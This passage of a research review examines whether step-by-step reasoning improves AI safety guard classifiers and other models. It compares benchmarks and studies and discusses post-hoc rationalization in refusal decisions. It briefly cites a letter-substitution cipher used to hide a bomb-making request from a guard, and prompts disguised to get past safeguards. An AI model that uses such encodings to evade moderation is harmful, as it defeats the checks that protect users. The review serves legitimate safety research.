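The two studies report similar results for the 1B model with reasoning but different results for the label-only model, and the baseline of Liu and colleagues looks faulty. Their label-only 1B model had an F1 of 88.0% at detecting refusals when trained on one dataset, but 68.1% after they added three more. For the 8B model, F1 fell from 87.7% to 56.6%. If the label-only 1B model had stayed at 88.0%, the overall gap between it and the reasoning model would have been 2.1 points instead of 6.3. On harmful responses, reasoning improved F1 by only 0.5 points for the 1B model and 0.3 for the 8B model.

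T5 scored seven points lower when it reasoned before answering. Na suspects exposure bias. In training, the model continues correct reasoning, but in use it continues its own, so early mistakes can build up. Na treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence, which seems right because such a small model may write poor reasoning.

ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that reads the whole text at once and outputs scores rather than text. Na named the trained version LeanGuard. It was the most accurate of the four, and it still reached 81.43% with a quarter of the training data. This shows that a small guard can do well without reasoning. But LeanGuard is also newer than the other models and differs in design, so the result doesn't show that removing the reasoning made it better.

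Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation of the 1B reasoning guard. This estimate counts a full pass over the input for every token of reasoning, but in practice, language models store their earlier computations and process only the new token. Calculated that way, with 300 tokens of input and 250 of reasoning, the reasoning guard would need about six times as much computation as LeanGuard. Reasoning still causes a serious delay for a single message, because the guard has to write those 250 tokens one after another. Liu and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown on a busy server that handles many messages at once, where their 1B guard took 26.6 milliseconds per message with reasoning and 8.4 without.

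Na concludes that reasoning doesn't help at 1B or 3B parameters. However, Na didn't train a label-only 3B model, and instead compared LeanGuard's score with GuardReasoner-3B's published score of 82.50%. The controlled result therefore covers only very small guard models trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

### Had the guard already decided?

Na attributes the lack of improvement to the guard reaching a verdict before it writes anything and then justifying it. Two experiments test this explanation.

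The first is the resampling test mentioned earlier, in which the guard wrote its reasoning several times for each input and the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. But a stable verdict doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. A model that works out 37 times 48 in writing should get 1,776 every time, even if it can't find the answer in a single pass. Testing whether the reasoning changed the verdict would require comparing it with the verdict the same guard gives without reasoning. The 5% may also not be small. If a guard is wrong on 15% of inputs, correcting its verdict on 5% of all inputs would remove a third of its errors.

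In the second experiment, Na fitted a linear probe to the guard's internal state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to states from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

This is better evidence that the guard decides early, but the probe may instead be detecting how dangerous the topic sounds, which doesn't change as the guard writes. Reasoning pushes a guard's scores toward the extremes, so 0.67 is low for a probe that reads the finished verdict. An average can also stay level while some cases rise and others fall. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes, as Korbak and colleagues propose.

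### Information and computation

Na also considers a theoretical argument against reasoning. Let X be the text, R the guard's reasoning and Y the correct label. The guard produces R from X, with some randomness in the choice of words, so anyone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y from R:

I(Y; R | X) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y once X is known. The equation is correct, but it describes a reader with unlimited ability to work out what X implies, which a guard model answering in a single pass doesn't have.

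A user might ask for bomb-making instructions in a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Decoding the message adds no information, because the coded text fully determines the plain text, but a guard model may still need to write out the plain text before it can recognise the request. Reasoning also adds no information to a mathematics problem, yet it clearly helps solve one. The fact that reasoning adds no information therefore doesn't show that it is useless for moderation.

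Na accepts this, but argues from the two experiments that the guard doesn't use its reasoning for such work. Na also found that a single weighted sum of LeanGuard's internal values separates harmful from harmless texts with a ROC AUC of 0.926. This suggests that the guard might not need to reason in this way, because most of the benchmark cases probably don't require several steps.

The equation also applies only when the guard is in use. During training, GPT-4o could see the correct labels when it wrote its reasoning, and it could draw on knowledge the small guard lacked. The guard can learn something from those explanations that it would not learn from the labels alone, which fits ThinkGuard's results.

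### Wrong training labels and strict thresholds

Guard models learn from imperfect labels, and Na tested how much this matters by corrupting some labels at random. LeanGuard's F1 fell from 83.0% with the original labels to 82.2% with 10% corrupted and 80.6% with 30% corrupted. The label-only T5 model's F1 fell about twice as fast.

Na presents this as evidence against the belief that reasoning guards are more robust. But the experiment didn't include a reasoning guard trained on corrupted labels, so it shows only that LeanGuard tolerates such labels well. A reasoning guard might do worse, since it would have to learn arguments for wrong conclusions, but this hasn't been tested.

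At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The two guards differ in design, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but the gap matches the loss that Chegini and colleagues found when they switched reasoning on in a single 8B guard. It is a stronger practical argument against reasoning in a guard than the F1 results, which are about equal for the two approaches.

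### Texts that break several rules

The standard benchmarks mostly require one yes-or-no verdict. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test with two tasks. In the first, which has 1,400 texts, the model has to name every violation in a text, choosing from a list of 12 such as insults, attacks on a religion or graphic violence. Of the unsafe texts, 81% contain at least two violations. The second task has 2,000 texts and four sets of rules for different websites. For example, the rules for an esports chat forbid insults about gender but allow general insults.

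Dong and colleagues ran two models with thinking on and off. Micro F1 pools all the labels, so it mostly reflects the common violations. Coverage is the average share of a text's violations that the model finds.

| | DeepSeek-v3.1, off | DeepSeek-v3.1, on | GLM-4.5, off | GLM-4.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming all violations** | | | | |
| Micro F1 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Macro F1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
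| Safe texts labeled safe | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Coverage | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| **Applying changing rules** | | | | |
| Average F1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| **Cost** | | | | |
| Seconds per text | 9.7 | 70.0 | 4.6 | 11.2 |

Thinking made both models worse on every measure of the first task. They missed more violations and flagged about twice as many safe texts, so they seem to have become worse at recognising violations rather than simply more lenient or more strict.

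Dong and colleagues hypothesize that the task requires strict adherence to explicit rules and that long reasoning leads the model away from their literal wording. They didn't test this, and the results on their second task give it little support. That task depends most on following the literal rules, yet thinking raised DeepSeek's score there from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowered GLM's by only 0.02. Long reasoning might instead make a model settle on the most important violation and neglect the rest, which would hurt only the first task.

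The labels may also favor one mode. DeepSeek-v3.1 was one of three models that labeled the benchmark, and human experts decided only the cases on which all three disagreed. If DeepSeek labeled the texts with thinking off, its scores in that mode would partly measure agreement with itself. GLM-4.5 did not label any texts, and its scores still fell, though by less, so such a bias can't explain the whole effect.

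Adding two solved examples to the prompt helped DeepSeek with the changing rules almost as much as thinking did. With thinking off, the examples raised its F1 from 0.60 to 0.64 without the sevenfold increase in time that thinking caused.

### Rules the guard has never seen

The main objection to these results is that the benchmarks test the wrong ability. Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores, and expects it to help with policies that combine several rules or require several steps. A company may also need a guard model to enforce its own rules, such as a ban on investment advice, and may want to change those rules without training a new model.

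OpenAI released two open-weight models for content moderation in October 2025. Each takes a written policy and a text, and reasons about the text before labeling it under that policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on a difficult internal test, in which a model gets credit for a text only if its labels are correct under every policy supplied. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose models OpenAI built them from scored 32.5% and 32.1%, and GPT-5 with thinking scored 43.2%.

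All of these models reason, so the results show the value of training a model to apply policies but don't isolate the value of reasoning. Access to the policy may matter more than reasoning. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, both models reached an F1 of 82.9% with OpenAI's policies in the prompt. GuardReasoner-8B, without those policies, scored 72.0% in tests by Liu and colleagues. The comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the finding that a rubric helped small judges more than thinking did on safety questions.

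A few studies have switched reasoning on and off in guards that read policies. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning guards did 3–4% better than non-reasoning ones on benchmarks with custom policies. It also reports that guards trained to work in both modes did worse with reasoning off than with it on, but still better than guards not trained to reason, so part of the benefit came from the training, as with ThinkGuard.

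*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison. The researchers, at the bank Capital One, trained a small Gemma 4 model to judge a text against a list of policies with reasoning off, on or automatic. They kept 20 categories of input out of the training data to test the model on new policies. They also tested *DynaGuard* (2025), an earlier guard with both modes, and a model they call SafeGuard-20b, apparently the smaller of OpenAI's two. The table gives F1 in percent.

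| | Standard benchmarks | New policies | Tokens written | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, off | 89.8 | 86.6 | 116 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, on | 90.0 | 88.2 | 1,069 | 11.6 |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 90.8 | 88.2 | 669 | 7.5 |
| DynaGuard-8B, off | 84.0 | 79.6 | 58 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard-8B, on | 84.8 | 79.4 | 151 | 6.7 |
| SafeGuard-20b, low effort | 91.2 | 86.7 | 199 | 8.1 |
| SafeGuard-20b, medium effort | 90.6 | 86.6 | 570 | 22.1 |
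| SafeGuard-20b, high effort | 82.8 | 77.7 | 1,600 | 63.0 |

AdaGuard's results fit the reply, because reasoning improved F1 by 1.6 points on new policies and by only 0.2 on standard benchmarks. But the larger gain is still small, and reasoning more than quadrupled the delay. Reasoning also did not improve DynaGuard's results on new policies. The test may favour reasoning, since Kazemi Rad and colleagues produced the reference verdicts with models that wrote out their reasoning.

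More reasoning effort didn't help SafeGuard-20b. High effort lowered its score on new policies by about nine points, and its scores on the five standard benchmarks also fell. If some responses reached a length limit before giving a verdict, that alone could produce such a drop.

### Does the guard use the policy?

A guard model can score well without using its policy, because a guard with no policy would also flag most forbidden texts as harmful. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by taking texts that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe".

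Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases without thinking and 82% with thinking. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, although its developers had trained it to apply written policies. The two percentages for Qwen3-4B may cover different texts, because the model caught far fewer violations without thinking (an F1 of 26.9%, compared with 55.1% with thinking). Alibaba may also have trained the thinking version separately, in which case reasoning would not be the only difference between the two versions.

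Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdict. Qwen3-4B's verdicts stayed the same in 79.6% of cases without thinking and 89.1% with it. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the order changed, while the thinking model's accuracy hardly changed.

These tests provide the best evidence for using reasoning in a guard model because they measure whether its verdicts depend on the rules supplied. F1 and recall on a fixed policy cannot measure this. A guard that relies mostly on harmful-sounding words may do well on ToxicChat but still block messages that a company has since decided to allow.

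The reasoning may not have to be written in words. Li and colleagues trained a 4B guard model to replace most of its written reasoning with ten internal states that it feeds back into itself, so that it writes only the verdict and the numbers of the rules broken. It was nearly as accurate as with full written reasoning and about five times as fast. It did learn from a model that reasoned in words, but the result still fits the distinction between information and computation. The benefit probably comes from the extra steps, and readable text is one way to provide them. Moderators would lose most of the explanation, though they would still see which rules the guard applied.

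### Reasoning about some messages only

Most messages are easy to judge, so reasoning about all of them wastes time. In its automatic mode, AdaGuard chooses for each policy whether to reason. It first labels the case as easy or hard, and reasons only if it is hard. AdaGuard learns to make this choice itself, whereas the judge router RACER uses a separate network for it.

During reinforcement learning, Kazemi Rad and colleagues also had the guard judge the hard cases without reasoning, and based the reward on both verdicts. The reward was 1.5 points if reasoning corrected a wrong direct verdict, -1.25 if it changed a right verdict to a wrong one, and -0.75 if both verdicts were wrong. If both were right, the reward was 1 point on a truly hard case and 0.8 on an easy one, which slightly discourages unnecessary reasoning. On new policies, automatic mode matched the F1 of constant reasoning and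 took about two thirds of the time.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policy-reading models for subtle harms, for cases where developers have too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where good explanations matter more than speed. The gpt-oss-safeguard technical report adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model checks, and sometimes runs the check in the background so that users don't wait. The small classifiers limit recall, because the reasoning model never checks the harmful messages they miss.

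## Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

DeepSeek-v3.1 and GLM-4.5 both got worse at naming every violation in a text when they reasoned first. Researchers have found similar losses outside moderation, including on questions that a model answers almost perfectly without reasoning. Many of these questions are artificial, but classifiers often face some of the same demands, such as ignoring most of a long text or applying a rule exactly as written.

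### Where reasoning helps most

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest survey of the benefits of chain of thought, but it predates most reasoning models. It covers 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers, drawn from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

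Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave a similar result. Scores rose by up to 66.9 points on grade-school mathematics but hardly changed on commonsense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues attribute most of the gain from reasoning to carrying out calculations. Results were better when a model translated a problem into formal steps and a program executed them than when the model did everything in writing.

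An average gain of 0.7 points on the other tasks could mean that reasoning has little effect, or that it corrects many answers and makes nearly as many wrong. In the second case, whether reasoning helps a classifier would depend heavily on its task.

### Why wrong answers tend to be long

Wrong answers usually come with longer reasoning than correct ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier finding that incorrect responses on difficult benchmarks used 225% more tokens, and *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) notes that shorter answers are more accurate on average. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) says that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Because models write more about harder questions, longer reasoning can be associated with lower accuracy even when reasoning helps on every question.

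Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard. Without reasoning, a model gets 94% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. With reasoning, it gets 96% of the easy ones right after about 400 tokens and 55% of the hard ones right after about 4,000. Reasoning improves accuracy on both halves and raises overall accuracy from 62% to 75.5%. But a plot of accuracy against reasoning length would slope steeply downwards, because the model reasons longer on the hard questions.

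Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem, but a mistake can still be the cause of a longer answer. A model that misreads a clue may run into a contradiction, go back and write thousands more tokens. Stopping the model earlier would not have corrected the mistake. In a better test, the experimenters set the amount of reasoning themselves.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied length in both ways, using nine models from 2025. For instructed length, they told the model in the prompt to use a stated reasoning budget in full. For OpenAI's models, whose reasoning users couldn't switch off, they instead set effort to low, medium or high. For natural length, they left the budget out of the prompt, drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length. They then compared the shortest answers to all the questions with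 the second shortest, and so on, so that every question counted equally at each rank.

The main tasks were counting two objects in a text padded with number puzzles or Python code, predicting a student's grade, and solving logic puzzles. The table lists only the models with a clear trend. The accuracy of the others stayed level or varied without a pattern.

| | Worse with longer instructed reasoning | Better with longer instructed reasoning | Worse in longer natural answers |
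|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with number puzzles | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | All three Claude models, o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Counting, with Python code | All three Claude models, Qwen3-32B | o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 | Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 |
| Predicting grades, no examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini |
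| Logic puzzles | None consistently | All three Claude models, o3-mini | All nine models |

On the logic puzzles, the effect of longer reasoning depended on how its length was varied. Each puzzle gives clues about several people and their attributes, and the model has to work out who has which. With no instructed budget, all nine models did worse in their longer answers, but a larger instructed budget raised accuracy overall for four of them and lowered it consistently for none.

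Gema and colleagues suggest that models explore without focus when no budget is stated, and that stating one may restrain them. They also observed that in the longest answers, models tested one hypothesis after another, particularly while trying to resolve contradictions. An early mistake would produce the same behaviour, so the puzzles are weak evidence that length itself lowers accuracy. The counting questions are better evidence, because the Claude models' accuracy fell under both methods.

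### Attention to irrelevant detail

In a counting question, you might be told that you have an apple and an orange and then be asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always two, but one to five irrelevant passages, such as statements about probabilities or snippets of code, appear between the setup and the final question.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions with number puzzles and to about 80% on questions with code. While reasoning, it typically considered the irrelevant details, arrived at the simple answer, and then returned to the details. All three Claude models also lost accuracy on the number puzzles when the prompt said they didn't have to use the whole reasoning budget, so the instruction to use all of it can't be the only cause.

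DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop in accuracy. On questions with five number puzzles, when it chose its own reasoning length, its accuracy was about 70% in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. However, its accuracy showed no clear decline when the researchers set the reasoning budget, so some of its long answers were probably long because its reasoning had already gone wrong.

Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B did better on number puzzles with a little reasoning than with none, but further reasoning added almost nothing. On the questions containing code, OpenAI's models improved with more reasoning effort but were still less accurate than Claude Opus 4 was after longer reasoning had lowered its accuracy, so a model that gets worse as it reasons can still be the better choice.

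The kind of irrelevant text also mattered. Gema and colleagues tried philosophical remarks about fruit, claims about cognitive biases and false statements about how many items other models had counted, and none lowered accuracy by more than about two points. The models seem to go wrong mainly when the irrelevant text looks like a problem to solve. If so, a classifier would be more likely to make errors on a text containing code or calculations than on one that is merely long.

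Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 also showed almost no change in accuracy with longer reasoning on four sets of grade-school arithmetic problems. One set contains irrelevant sentences, but they are easy, unlike the number puzzles in the counting questions, which are harder than the questions themselves. The models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on the arithmetic, so this was a weak test of longer reasoning. The same three models mostly held steady or improved with more reasoning on nine older tasks that researchers had collected because larger models did worse on them than smaller ones.

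*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested distraction with material closer to what a deployed system might read. The researchers took questions from 11 datasets and added a random document, an unrelated chat history or a misleading passage written to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 on the original questions, 70.8 with a random document and 48.0 with a misleading passage.

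Lee and colleagues report that accuracy in these noisy settings fell as reasoning grew longer. Some of that trend may again arise because confused models reason for longer, and the drop from 77.8 to 48.0 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the model reasoned in every condition. Their training experiment shows more clearly that the weakness depends partly on training. With misleading passages, Qwen3-4B scored 24.6 on average, and a different prompt raised this only to 25.0. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised it to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for identifying the useful information in its reasoning raised it to 33.4.

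### Answering a more familiar question

A model can also misunderstand a simple question. Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles, including the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that two people in a group of only 23 probably share a birthday. In their version, they tell the model that in a room of n people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is 50.7%, then ask how many rooms there are (the answer is one).

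Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on questions that resembled a known paradox as the instructed reasoning budget grew. They often began by noting the resemblance, then applied the method for solving the paradox. Adding irrelevant puzzles to the text raised accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise. Distraction therefore doesn't explain these errors. The models replaced the literal question with a more familiar one, and longer reasoning gave them room to work through that one instead.

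### Replacing a good first estimate

In the grade task, the model reads facts about a student, including hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress, and predicts a grade from 0 to 10. Every fact could plausibly matter, but study hours are the best predictor in the data, with a correlation of 0.73.

Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave only slightly too much weight to facts other than study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. The prompt didn't specify how much each fact should count. When the model guessed quickly, it relied on the obvious fact, while longer reasoning let it find reasons to count several others. A classifier that combines several signals into a severity score without seeing any labeled cases must also judge how much each signal should count.

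Longer reasoning mostly stopped lowering accuracy when the prompt also gave 8 or 16 other students with their grades. Predictions improved for all the models, which looked for the students most like the one in question and based the prediction on them. Only o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning. For the others, the length of the reasoning no longer had much effect on accuracy.

### Rules that are hard to put into words

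People also do worse on some tasks when they explain their thinking. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six such tasks from psychology and tested whether chain of thought also makes models do worse on them. The table shows results for three of the models, first answering directly and then with chain of thought. Figures are accuracy in percent, except for the vehicle task, where they are the average number of rounds needed to learn every label.

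| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain of thought usually did harm** | | | |
| Artificial grammar | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Recognising a face | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Vehicles, rounds to learn | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| **Mixed or no effect** | | | |
| Spotting a contradiction | 53.2 → 93.9 | 62.7 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 67.5 |
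| Tilting cups of water | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Choosing the best apartment, closest options | 47 → 45 | 35 → 50 | 50 → 62 |

The artificial grammar task is a pure classification problem. A hidden set of rules determines which letters may follow which. The model sees 15 strings that obey the rules and must then say whether a new string does. Half of the new strings obey the rules, and the others differ from a valid string by one letter. The rules are complicated to state, but a model can become familiar with the patterns they produce.

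On this task, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 23.1 points on the full set of problems. The most quoted result is a drop of 36.3 points, from 94.0% for GPT-4o without reasoning to 57.7% for the reasoning model o1-preview. That result compares two different models on a tenth of the problems, so the 23.1-point drop is a better measure of the effect of reasoning.

In the face task, the model was shown a picture of a person and had to find another picture of that person among five faces. All five fit the same description of age, hair, eye colour and other features, so words couldn't distinguish them. All six models did worse with chain of thought, though for one the drop was small enough to be chance.

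The vehicle task is the clearest example of reasoning making a classifier less accurate. A model had to learn the labels of ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. Without reasoning, GPT-4o labeled all ten vehicles correctly by the second or third round. With chain of thought, it got only about eight right after 15 rounds, the score it would get by using the 80% feature alone. It kept looking for a general rule instead of looking up the earlier answers. A strong instruction to match license plates removed the loss, so the model could use them while reasoning but didn't by default.

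Reasoning lowers people's accuracy on the remaining tasks for reasons that don't apply to models. The people in the contradiction experiment had no training in logic, whereas models' training data includes a great deal of it. People who imagine tilting a cup can draw on bodily experience, which a model lacks whether or not it reasons. People also forget most of the facts about four apartments, but a model can reread them. Even so, one model, Llama 3.1 70B, did much worse on the apartment task with chain of thought, because it often failed to give an answer.

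Liu, Geng and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from the study by Sprague and colleagues. None of 100,000 random samples from the larger set had as large an average loss in accuracy as their 50 results. Psychology is therefore a good guide to where reasoning may lower accuracy, though the comparison doesn't show how common such tasks are in practice.

These models date from 2024, and only o1-preview was trained to reason at length. More recent tests of related abilities suggest that the problem hasn't disappeared. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, reports that extended thinking helped with social intent, where the literal reading is often wrong. This suggests that, in moderation, reasoning may help with hints and sarcasm, even though people find these hard to explain. But on some questions about physics or the scope of a phrase, thinking gave a model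 the chance to abandon a correct first answer.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers, and limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. The effect of the limit is stronger evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy than the correlation alone. Models also tended to start from the answer options and try to justify one. They were less easily misled by wrong options when made to work out an answer before matching it to an option.

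### Following written rules exactly

A classifier with a written policy may have to follow its rules exactly. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested this kind of instruction following with 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as using no commas or writing a certain number of words. Five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models answered with thinking on and off.

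Thinking changed overall pass rates only slightly, lowering them by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points for the Qwen3 models and leaving them level or raising them by up to 3.3 points for the Hunyuan models. But between 10% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Hunyuan-7B passed 63.4% of prompts both with and without thinking, although its result changed on 23.5% of all prompts.

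Thinking helped with instructions that require counting or planning across the whole answer, such as a word count, but hurt on instructions about exact form, such as writing only in lowercase or ending with a given phrase. For the Qwen3 models, the pass rate rose by 5.3 points on the first group and fell by 8.5 on the second. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so they were bound to fit those models. The Hunyuan results are better evidence. There, the pass rate rose by 11 to 20 points on the first group and fell by 5 to 10 on the second.

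Longer answers explain much of the loss on instructions about exact form, since each additional word is another chance to use a forbidden comma. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was only about two points. A classifier that returns a single label has few chances to make such mistakes. Thinking also made almost no difference to how well models followed instructions to choose from a fixed set of answers, which is the format most classifiers use.

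Senthil Kumar found little sign that reasoning leads a model to interpret the rule more loosely, which is the explanation Dong and colleagues gave for the losses in content moderation. When thinking spoiled an answer that required counting or planning, the reasoning tended to match the wording of the rule more closely than in other cases. There were only 39 such answers, and the score measures relevance, not correct interpretation. Still, in many of these failures the model seems to have discussed the rule and then broken it, whereas in the birthday question it never considered the literal question.

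Switching to thinking mode may cause some of the harm before the model writes any reasoning. Senthil Kumar took cases where thinking had led the model to break an exact-form rule, and copied internal values from the successful run into the failed one at a point where the model had read the prompt but written nothing. In 52% of cases, at least one such replacement corrected the answer, which suggests that thinking mode already changes how the model processes the instruction. But each case allowed dozens of attempts, and almost any disturbance might correct some borderline answers.

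Legal citation is a harder test of following rules. American lawyers format citations according to the *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages that specifies even which commas to italicize. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) gave models complete information about a source and counted a citation as right only if it matched the answer key, including italics and small capitals. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in percent.

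| | Court documents | Law review articles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, no rules supplied | 66.3 | 18.1 | 42.2 |
| Medium thinking, no rules supplied | 69.7 | 25.3 | 47.5 |
| Thinking off, relevant rules supplied | 79.2 | 47.1 | 63.1 |

Thinking raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy here, mostly by improving typography, although Dahl and Martínez describe the gain as too small to be useful. Thinking had made the Qwen3 and Hunyuan models worse at exact form, and the difference may be due to GPT-5.6 Sol being a much stronger model. Typography still caused most of its errors in law review citations. Ignoring typography errors would have raised its accuracy with thinking from 25.3% to 64.5%.

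Putting the relevant rules in the prompt helped about four times as much as turning on thinking, and doing both helped only slightly more than the rules alone. Even with the rules, the model got more than a third of citations wrong, so applying the rules is much of the difficulty.

Dahl and Martínez therefore had the models only identify the parts of each citation, and used an ordinary program to apply the formatting rules. Across six models with thinking off, average accuracy rose from 42.6% to 75.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model without the program, rose from 22.7% to 77.0%. Claude Opus 5, the strongest without the program, had scored 51.3%. The same approach could work for the parts of a moderation policy that a program can check, such as a banned link or an age limit, but not for deciding whether a remark is an insult.

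## When reasoning defends a verdict: refusals, self-review and persuasive explanations

Longer reasoning made models miss the counting and birthday questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Reasoning can also fail when a model settles on a verdict first and then writes an argument for it, so that the reasoning changes nothing. Na suspected guard models of doing this. Other researchers have looked for it in models that decide whether to refuse a request. They have also studied what happens when a model reviews its own work or reads another model's justification.

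### A test for rationalization

The text alone seldom shows whether a model is rationalizing, because an argument written after the decision can read the same as one that led to it. A more useful definition counts reasoning as rationalization if measurements show both that an observer could predict the verdict before the model wrote any reasoning and that changing the reasoning seldom changes the verdict.

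Neither measurement is enough by itself to show that reasoning only defends a verdict the model has already reached. A model may still need reasoning to reach a verdict that an observer can predict. A verdict may also stay the same under new reasoning because it is right each time, so Na's resampling test did not settle the question for guard models.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took both measurements on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models chose between two answers to questions about logic, sports, social behaviour and anachronisms. A linear probe on the model's internal state at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with a ROC AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. For each combination of model and task, the researchers then replaced the reasoning before 50 correct answers with an ellipsis. In 18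 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed.

While the model was reasoning, they also pushed its internal state in the direction the probe had found. This often reversed the answer, and more reliably than equally large pushes in random directions did. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it was being pushed towards. But the push acted on every token, so it may have changed the answer only by changing the reasoning.

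### Deciding whether to refuse

A model that refuses a request has in effect classified it as one it should not answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined this decision in four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They tested the models on 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and 2,885 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous. Four guard models classified each response as a refusal or not.

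A linear probe on the first token of the thinking block predicted the model's eventual decision with a ROC AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The word at that position predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the model's internal state, where it appeared near the end of the prompt. But the probe, like Na's, may have detected only how dangerous the request sounded.

To see how soon the decision settles, Ri and colleagues had each model write eight chains of thought per prompt, and cut each chain after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. From each cut chain they drew eight final responses. If q is the share of those responses that refuse, their measure of continuation variance is

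E[4q(1 − q)]

where E stands for the average over the chains. If seven of the eight responses refuse, q is 0.875 and the value for that chain is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.44. The value is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly. Eight tosses of a fair coin would give 0.875 on average, because they often don't split exactly four to four.

All four models were below 0.2 after only a fifth of the reasoning. A value of 0.2 could mean that every cut chain leads to the same decision about 95% of the time, or that a fifth of the chains split evenly and the rest are unanimous.

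Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly continues what the opening began, but this measure can't establish that. If all eight responses refuse after 20% of a chain and all eight comply after 100%, the variance is zero both times, although the decision has reversed. The measure also leaves out differences between chains. For a single prompt, if q̄ is the average of q over its chains, the total variation has two parts:

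4q̄(1 − q̄) = E[4q(1 − q)] + 4 Var(q)

The second part is the variation that depends on which chain the model wrote. If four chains always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance, the first part is 0 and the second is 1. The continuation variance would then be zero even though the chain fully determined whether the model refused.

Turning thinking off is a more direct test. Ri and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority decisions. The decisions differed on 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Some of these changes would also occur between two runs in the same mode. Of the four models, apparently only Qwen3-8B was trained to work in both modes, so the others may behave oddly with thinking off.

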